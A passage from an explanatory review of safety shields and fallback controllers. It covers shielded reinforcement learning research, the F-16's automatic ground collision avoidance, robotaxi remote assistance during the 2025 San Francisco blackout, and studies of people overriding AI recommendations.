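They compared these with two unfiltered learners. One, constrained policy optimisation, tries to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit. The other uses the same learning method as the filtered learners, and its only safety measure is that an episode ends after a violation, so the learner loses all later reward.

Over five random seeds, learners behind the rollout monitor committed no violations on either task. Learners behind the value monitor committed some, but fewer than either unfiltered learner. On the goal task, both filtered learners earned about as much as the unfiltered learner that used the same method. On the circle task, the learner behind the rollout monitor earned significantly more than all the others and also learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting practice on attempts that ended at the wall.

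These results support the practical method better than the theorem, because neither monitor is a perfect filter. The rollout monitor is safe, but it accepts only states from which this particular fallback can stop within 100 steps, which may be far fewer than the kernel contains. The value monitor accepts some unsafe states and rejects some safe ones, and the team tried several thresholds for it and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations.

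The comparison also omits the reward of the best safe policy, which is the quantity the theorem is about. A filter can only remove options, so if a filtered learner beats an unfiltered one, the unfiltered learner had not found the best policy available to it. Matching or beating that learner therefore does not show that the filter left the best achievable reward unchanged. Both tasks are also fairly easy to do well in while staying safe, since the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars. A harder test would use a task in which the best safe route runs close to the edge of the kernel.

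Training the fallback took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each learner, and the violation counts cover only the learners. But the same fallback can be used for any number of tasks as long as the car and the hazards stay the same.

### Shields that allow some risk

Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. In many settings no controller can achieve that, so engineers set a limit such as 5% instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter does not always exist under such a limit, even if the engineer knows every probability exactly.

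In their counterexample, a system moves to one of two rooms with equal probability. In either room, the agent can take a harmless action or one that certainly ends in failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. An agent that is reckless in only one room fails half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe agent must therefore allow the reckless action in the left room for one such agent and in the right room for another. But then it also allows an agent that is reckless in both rooms, which always fails. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it has information only about the room the agent is in, and the agent's safety also depends on what it would have done in the other room.

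Heck and colleagues build shields that are as permissive as they can be while staying safe. They start from a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, and go through a log of choices that an agent has proposed. They add each choice to the allowed list if even the worst agent that keeps to the extended list would stay within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because an early choice can use up the risk that a more useful one needed.

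The table gives the percentage of proposed actions that the shields allowed for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety.

| Task | Classical shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 77.1 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Drone delivery, small grid | 20.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 65.6 |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 16.0 | 16.0 | 25.6 | 74.3 |

A popular alternative compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. It was sometimes more permissive but gave no protection. On the power management task, it allowed every action, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time whether the limit was 1% or 20%.

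In these experiments the model is exact and the replacement actions are the safest available, so the blocked actions result from the limit itself and from how the shield shares out the permitted risk, not from an uncertain model or a weak fallback. The share of actions allowed also depends heavily on the agent. On the large grid, the classical shield allowed 98.7% of the actions of an agent trained to be timid, but 16.0% of the greedy agent's. Heck and colleagues measured how many actions each shield allowed and how often the agent failed, but not how much reward the blocked actions would have brought.

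### Shields built from samples

Engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities. Suppose an action leads to failure 2% of the time and the limit is 5%. If 2 out of 100 trials fail, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so a cautious shield blocks the action. If 20 out of 1,000 trials fail, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, and the shield allows the same action with the same fallback.

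Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. Their shield assumes an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals permit. It also avoids the problem of the two rooms by requiring the learner to assign each room a risk budget before the system moves to one of them. The average budget may not exceed 50%, so the learner can give the left room 100% and the right room nothing, or the reverse, but it cannot give both 100%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield allows only policies that are safe in the worst case, and that the best policy it allows comes as close as desired to the best of all policies that are safe in the worst case.

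The experiments tested robust shields on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. They compared these with a shield built from the true probabilities and one built from simple estimates without intervals. With few samples, the robust shields kept the failure rate well within the safety limit but earned less reward. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew, the robust shields' reward approached that of the shield built from the true probabilities. The shield without intervals often earned a high reward even with few samples, but it frequently broke the safety limit when samples were small or moderate.

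The experiment includes a shield with the true probabilities, so the reward gap at each sample size can be attributed mainly to uncertainty about the model. The curves average only three seeds, with 15 episodes per evaluation, so small differences between them mean little.

### Shields that improve during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every action in a simulator beforehand, but a learner in the real world has to collect the data while it is behind the shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the probabilities and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the safest choices afterwards. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage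 point of the lowest. Brorholt and colleagues call this second rule the fallback, although it involves no separate controller.

The experiments covered 21 configurations across five environments, with 100 runs of each. At the start, cautious shields used the fallback rule most of the time because every action looked too risky. After one or two updates, most of them usually found an action that met the 5% limit. The exception was a task in which an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, because the shield needed more data to learn the other aircraft's behaviour. How often a shield used the fallback therefore depended mainly on how much it still had to learn.

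A cautious shield can also prevent the learner from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. Brorholt and colleagues let the learner ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. Without this exception, learners stopped looking for other routes once the shield allowed one, and in two environments they missed better ones. However, the unshielded random actions can be unsafe.

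One of these two environments rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. When the shield used the true probabilities, the learner earned a reward of 19.9 and its final policy was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With learned probabilities, it earned 8.3 and was unsafe in about 4%. Both shields followed the same rule, so most of the lost reward must come from having to learn the model, including the routes the learner never tried.

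More frequent updates did not reliably help. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes reduced the reward to −2.3, while updating every 2,000 raised it to 12.9 but also raised the share of unsafe episodes to 8.2%. In another environment, with holes to avoid, more frequent updates gave the higher reward. The reward also dropped temporarily after some updates because the learner faced different rules. The theorem by Oh and colleagues does not cover this situation because it assumes that the filter never changes.

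The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In an environment with a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the learner take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. Shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road. The reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1 because the safe road was less rewarding, not because of a flaw in the shield.

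### Learning from a fixed record

Baseline bootstrapping learns from a fixed record and copies the existing policy wherever the record contains too few examples, so if that policy is unsafe there, the new one will be too. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) put a shield around both the learner and the policy it copies. They estimate intervals from the record, block actions whose worst-case risk is too high, and spread the blocked probability evenly over the remaining actions. For example, if the old policy chose four actions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the shield blocks the last two, the first two rise to 55% and 45%.

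Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each record size. With small records, the shielded learners did better on average, and their advantage was generally larger in the worst ten runs. With large records, the two usually performed about equally. But in a Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average than the full set of unshielded runs at every record size.

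In a task that involved crossing a frozen lake, shielded learners with little recorded data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, so they earned rewards just above zero. Unshielded learners also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions. The shield prevented the damage but could not provide the knowledge needed to do the task.

The policies that produced the records were deliberately poor fallbacks. Half of their behaviour was random in three of the tasks, and 95% was random in the fourth. The shield therefore had a lot to correct, and it might add less to a carefully designed baseline. It also had information that an ordinary learner may lack about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

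On some tasks, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the record grew. With more data, the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed limit, and the shield stopped correcting some of the old policy's bad choices. The wider intervals had made the shield stricter than its nominal limit, which happened to help a bad policy.

### A weak fallback or an uncertain model

Override logs can be identical whether the fallback is weak or the monitor's model of it is uncertain. When a car's brakes might deliver anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the monitor must limit the car to 15.5 m/s at 30 metres from an obstacle. If engineers then measure the brakes and find that they always deliver at least 7 m/s², the limit rises to 20.5 m/s without any change to the car. If they find that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the limit stays at 15.5 m/s until someone installs better brakes.

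The experiments with robust and adaptive shields include a shield built from the true probabilities, so they can isolate the effect of an uncertain model. They cannot measure the effect of a weak fallback, because their shields compute the safest available actions from the model instead of relying on a separate controller. Oh and colleagues used a separate fallback but did not compare it with a better or worse one.

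Both problems can occur together in Goodall (2026), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. The fallback is a simple linear controller that engineers have proved can hold the system inside a small region around a resting point. How the system moves is unknown, so a Gaussian process estimates it from experience. This statistical method gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wide where data are scarce. The monitor applies the test from model predictive shielding to these predictions. It accepts a proposal only if the whole range of likely states stays safe and ends inside the region where the fallback is proved to work.

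In ten tests with five runs each, this system was always safe by the end of training, although some violations occurred early, before the model's margins of error were accurate. The learner remained unsafe without its shield. It had practised mostly inside the learned model, where nothing overrode it, and on some tasks the most rewarding behaviour was unsafe.

The most informative test used a simulated one-legged robot that earns one point per step for staying upright and extra points for hopping forward. The shield intervened on all 1,000 steps, so the learner contributed nothing, and the robot earned exactly 1,000 points. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the fallback and the size of the region in which it had been proved safe.

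A comparison in the same paper supports that explanation. Two versions of model predictive shielding, one with a simple fallback and one with a planner, had the exact equations of motion and faced no random disturbances. They also earned exactly 1,000 points in every run, which suggests that their learners did not get to hop either. If so, a better model would have made no difference. A learner without a shield earned 1,005 on average and was safe 97.6% of the time, so there was little reward to lose on this task.

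The other tasks are harder to interpret. On one with an awkwardly placed obstacle, Goodall's system scored 22.9, while the simple version of model predictive shielding scored −1.8 despite its exact model. Knowing less about the system cannot have helped, so the difference probably comes from how the two learners trained, or from chance. Giving Goodall's shield the exact equations and changing nothing else would show how much uncertainty lowers the score. For the hopping robot, a simpler test would be to start the fallback just outside its proved region. The engineers would need a better proof if it usually recovered from there, and a better fallback if it fell over.

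## Aircraft and driverless cars in service

Controlled tests like the one suggested for the hopping robot are rarely possible with aircraft and cars in service, so the evidence comes from accident records, company filings and official inquiries. These sources cover events that few engineers would think to simulate, such as a pilot fainting during a turn or a third of a city's traffic lights going out at once.

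### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor, flying nearby, called "recover" three times over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

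In the F-16's collision-avoidance system, the untrusted controller is the pilot and the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes software that compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. To wait until the last moment, the software has to predict the recovery as well as the dive. It must calculate how low the aircraft would sink if the recovery began now, and act just before that lowest point would touch the ground.

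The strength of the pull determines how long the software can wait. Suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 141 metres of height every second, and rolling upright takes one second. If the pull then bends the flight path upwards with acceleration *a*, the aircraft loses a further

(v²/a) × (1 − cos 45°)

before it flies level. That is 586 metres at 20 m/s² and 293 metres at 40 m/s². Including the roll, the weaker recovery must begin at least 727 metres above flat ground and the stronger one at least 434 metres, which the jet reaches about two seconds later. A pilot who plans to pull out of an attack dive at 600 metres would lose control to the weaker system every time and to the stronger one never. As with the braking car, a stronger fallback leaves the untrusted controller more room. The gain is smaller here because a harder pull does nothing to shorten the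 roll.

The designers could not simply choose the hardest pull the airframe allows. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must remain free to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation, so the system may act only when a collision requires it.
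3. Prevent collisions.

The first requirement limits how hard the fallback can pull, and the second limits how early it can act. Preventing collisions comes last because flying close to the ground is part of an F-16 pilot's job, and a system that kept seizing the controls could cause accidents or lead pilots to switch it off. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The designers used a recovery system that pilots triggered themselves to help define a nuisance, presumably because the moment a pilot chooses to recover indicates when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance.

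The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system (Auto GCAS) since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the newer F-35 fleet.

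The count includes saves but not nuisance activations, so it measures success at the third priority but not the second. The designers' abstract describes how to "basically eliminate nuisances", but this is a claim about the design rather than a record of service. Counting a save also requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if he might have pulled up half a second later.

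The older F-16 system only warned the pilot, who had to recover the aircraft himself. A former pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that it usually worked late or at very low altitude, and that it gave nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. The Arizona dive is about the closest thing in service records to a comparison of the two fallbacks, because both the cockpit warnings and the automatic recovery went off. The warnings were useless because the pilot had fainted.

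### Safe stops and remote advisers

A driverless taxi has two main fallbacks for its driving software. One is an automatic safe stop, in which the car pulls over or halts where it is. The other is a person in a distant office who looks through the car's cameras and gives advice.

A driverless vehicle can fall back to a safe stop without a person's help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that a lorry should remain safe if its request for help goes unanswered, for instance by pulling off the motorway. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* reports that during a Beijing hailstorm in September 2025, taxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over on their own. A remote worker then spent several hours checking each car and calling the passengers.

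A safe stop protects passengers but does not get them to their destination. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) argues that even acceptably safe cars will sometimes get stuck mid-journey and need a person to get them going again. A remote adviser can provide that help. In an example from Motional's letter to the senator, a car facing a blocked pick-up area stops and proposes a plan. The adviser approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. If the adviser cannot solve the problem, the company may send somebody to the car.

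Advisers cannot help with an emergency that lasts half a second. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says in its letter that its requests for advice are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. The driving software stays in control and may reject the advice. In one case the software delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. A slow adviser should therefore delay the passenger rather than cause a crash, as long as the car is waiting somewhere safe.

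Companies give their remote staff different powers. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote its letter. At Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates with controls like those in a car, according to an account published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. One session with a remote driver may replace several short pieces of advice, so it would be unfair to compare these companies by their number of sessions.

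Software that can reject a remote adviser's advice can still follow wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote adviser gave it wrong information. The adviser was the fallback and showed poor judgement, which a larger staff would not necessarily have prevented.

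### What the companies disclose

Markey asked seven American operators how often their cars receive remote help and how often that help changes what the car does. According to his office, all seven refused to give the frequency. Waymo wrote only that requests per mile have fallen, and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many sessions there were.

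Even a published request rate would not measure how often cars are overridden, because a car may solve the problem itself after sending a request, or receive an answer that only confirms its plan. The closest equivalent of an override is a request whose answer changes what the car does.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. That is 43 cars per agent, though some cars will be parked or charging at any given moment. By June, the fleet had grown to 3,500 cars and was making more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). If the number on duty had stayed at 70, each agent would have covered 50 cars. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and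 Pony.ai reported one for every 20 in early 2025, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Most of the other figures measure only the delay in transmitting a signal. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The senator's office found averages of up to 300 milliseconds at other companies and treats the variation as a serious risk. It would be a serious risk for remote drivers, but advisers' cars wait for an answer or carry on by themselves, so a tenth of a second matters much less than how long the request waits in a queue.

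### How many cars one adviser can serve

If *N* cars are on the road, each sends *r* requests an hour, and each request takes an agent *h* hours to handle, the average number of agents at work is

N × r × h.

If each car sends *r* requests an hour and an agent needs *h* hours for each request, *S* agents can serve at most *S*/(*r* × *h*) cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The 2,000 requests keep an average of 16.7 agents busy. With 20 agents on duty, the company could in theory run 1,200 cars.

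It should run fewer cars, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard formula for such queues, which assumes that requests come at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of about 3 seconds with 1,000 cars and about 29 seconds with 1,150. Adding 15% to the fleet makes the wait nearly ten times as long, even though the agents are as skilled as before.

Now suppose something unusual triples the request rate to six an hour for each of the 1,000 cars. The 20 agents can still answer only 40 requests a minute. Each car drives for ten minutes between requests, so only 400 cars can be moving at any time. The other 600 stand still, and each request takes 15 minutes to resolve, including the wait. Doubling the staff, halving the handling time or halving the request rate would each reduce the number of stationary cars to 200.

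Better driving software makes this problem easier to overlook. If each car normally needed help only once an hour, the company could run the same fleet with about half the staff. A disruption that raised the rate to six requests an hour would then stop even more cars, because the smaller staff could answer fewer requests. A fallback sized for an untrusted controller that rarely needs help has little spare capacity when requests surge across the fleet.

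The formula also shows that a staffing ratio is weak evidence of how rarely the software needs people. Human Progress argues that the need is rare because Waymo has only 70 agents for 3,000 cars, which may be true. But four million miles a week come to about 340 miles per agent per hour. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 80% of the time, each could handle 96 requests an hour, or one for every 3.5 miles driven. Waymo's cars may request help far less often than that, but we can't tell from the number of agents.

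### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

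Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company gave the state regulator some figures. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually.

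These stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing still. Waymo cautions that not all of them involved dark signals, since ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour also caused some. The number of stops is therefore an upper limit on how many long stops the backlog caused. Their durations would be a better measure of the harm, but Waymo did not give them.

The agents seem to have been competent at the task. A person looking through a car's cameras can easily tell whether it may cross a dark junction, and on an ordinary day the agents answered promptly. But too many cars needed the same check. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the staffing, but the rule for when a car requests confirmation was also part of the design. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation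 checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

A check that takes five seconds is worth making even if it is almost never necessary, but one that takes 15 minutes while the car blocks a junction is worthwhile only if crossing without it would be quite risky. On that evening, the cars kept requesting checks even as the wait grew longer. A better switching rule would take the length of the queue into account, as in the research on deferring to congested experts.

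A stopped car is safe for its passengers but not always for other people, so the safe stop did not solve the problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on one day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS notes that this may be hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each car separately.

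Emergency dispatchers then had to wait in a second queue when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

The city's evidence supports some of Waymo's account and contradicts other parts:

- The number of manual retrievals agrees. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 from a hearing in March, which fits the remaining 4% of 1,593. Its statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, however, seems to confuse stops with cars.
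- Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. One car is not a backlog, though it was hardly a good place for one to stop.
- Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars. The city documented at least four in which they moved immobilised driverless cars.
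- Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides does not clear the streets, because the empty cars still have to reach a depot or a parking space.

The city also admits that its staff were busy with the emergency and kept incomplete records, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo has since installed an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. At the March hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

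The published changes to the cars reduce the number of requests but do not address the size of the staff. This could be effective, since halving requests helped as much as doubling the staff in the worked example. Its safety depends on how often agents used to answer "no" to a car at a dark junction. If they almost never did, the checks were needlessly cautious; otherwise, removing them takes away some protection. Waymo has the data to answer this, but it keeps the proportion of sessions that change a car's plan confidential.

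Mass stoppages have also happened at companies other than Waymo and without a power cut. On 31 March 2026, a system failure at Baidu stalled nearly 100 cars in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). After the San Francisco outage, Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that regulators should govern how companies use remote assistance. California's new rules partly do this. Companies must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, Automotive Fleet reports, and must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Particle News' *California Lets Police Cite AV Manufacturers for Driverless Car Violations*. These rules set a minimum speed for the human fallback in emergencies, when it is hardest to meet.

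### Disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time someone or something switched off the autonomous mode, and it published the reports. The counts looked like a measure of override frequency, and journalists and investors often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

The ranking was misleading because companies could have different reasons for switching the system off. Suppose two companies test identical software over 100,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over near every school, and they do so 500 times. The other tells them to wait for a clear danger, and they do so 20 times. The second company appears 25 times better, although its cars drive no differently and its testing may well be more dangerous.

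Disengagement counts also leave out most remote help. The autonomous mode stays on when a remote adviser answers a question, so a car could stand at a junction for ten minutes without a disengagement, while a remote driver who took the controls for ten seconds would presumably cause one. The count therefore depends on how a company has built its fallback as well as on how often the car needs it.

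The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has abolished these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A test driver's takeover now counts as a reportable failure only if it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Under a draft of the rules described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, companies testing driverless cars would report such failures monthly and those with a deployment permit quarterly.

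California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds immobilised vehicles and hard braking to the list. Immobilisations are the most useful of these figures for judging a fallback because they show when a safe stop has left a car stuck, though they don't show whether the car needed to stop.

### Roads, software and staff change together

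None of these operators has published a trial in which it varied only the fallback. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. That figure covers the driving software, the safe stops and the advisers together, so it can't be used to estimate how having fewer or more advisers would affect crashes, stranded passengers or journey times.

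Operators also choose where their cars drive, though regulators sometimes decide for them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, and that the company then stopped using interstates nationwide. Waymo also recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. If requests for help from its cars become less frequent next year, the reason could be better software or easier roads. A company may need more help because it trusts its fallback enough to enter a difficult city centre, while even a company with a poor fallback will need little help if it keeps to quiet suburbs.

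The power cut was the closest thing to an experiment, because requests for help rose abruptly, faster than the staff could grow. But it also filled the streets with confused drivers while Waymo was withdrawing cars. An operator could learn more on ordinary days by randomly assigning some cars a stricter rule for when to ask for help, or some shifts a larger staff, and comparing waiting times, stops and needless checks. Waymo already logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it has most of the measurements such a trial would need.

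## Studies of people who can override an algorithm

Robotaxi companies keep the effect of their remote advisers confidential, but psychologists can measure something similar in a laboratory. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a case and a computer's recommendation and then makes the final decision. The participant is the fallback, and also the monitor and the switching rule, because nobody else decides when to overrule the computer. If the researchers also test the participants and the computer separately, they can calculate whether the power to override helped:

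accuracy together = accuracy of the system alone + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

where the last two terms are shares of all cases. In yes-or-no decisions, a person therefore adds value only if more than half of their overrides are right.

### Who does better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments measured different things, so the analysis converts each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

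People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 on average, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination beat people by 0.46 on tasks where they were better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about human override. On tasks where the AI was better, removing the person's power to override it would have improved scores on average.

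Two of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews, they overruled four more of its right answers than wrong ones. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures.

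Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a weak fallback tends to be a weak monitor too, although the two abilities are separate in principle. The evidence is indirect, because the analysis mostly compares different tasks instead of more and less skilled people on the same task. An AI's mistakes about birds, for example, may be easier to see than its mistakes on other tasks.

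Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people without it, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. Combinations beat people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. The earlier finding that skilled people gain from a weaker AI's advice has therefore not clearly held for newer systems. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

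Participants in such experiments have little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers gave such feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where the AI explained its answers, they scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. The larger gap makes sense, since people can use explanations to catch errors only if they learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But no study in the set varied only the feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed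 in other ways.

### A lie detector that people didn't believe

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read short written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Half of the accounts contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

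The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The good detector scored 0.90 by itself, but the people who used it scored only 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, which is not a significant difference. (These are not percentages of correct answers, although they are easy to mistake for them.)

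Participants with the good detector moved its accusations of lying about 17 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only about 3 points towards the lying end. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it. Some of this is due to the scale, because a verdict near the end leaves more room for disagreement and the participants' slider started in the middle. But their changes to "truthful" verdicts did not grow significantly with the detector's confidence, so participants were probably also reluctant to call someone a liar.

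The experiment had no group without a detector, but earlier research found that ordinary people detect lies at about chance level. The participants' overrides were therefore little better than guesses, and a guess does the most damage when it replaces a confident verdict from an accurate system.

### Sending people the hard questions

Designers often let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and send only the rest to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using the AI model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered general knowledge, science, long texts and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, the AI got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point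 gain over the AI alone from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions these were, and did not predict them at all among the deception questions.

The researchers then looked at 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident. Without help, people answered 28.4% of these correctly, compared with 43.5% for individuals across the whole test set, so routing by the AI's confidence had sent people questions that they also found hard. The AI answered 37.7% correctly. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, they answered 38.3% correctly, which is less than one question more than the AI.

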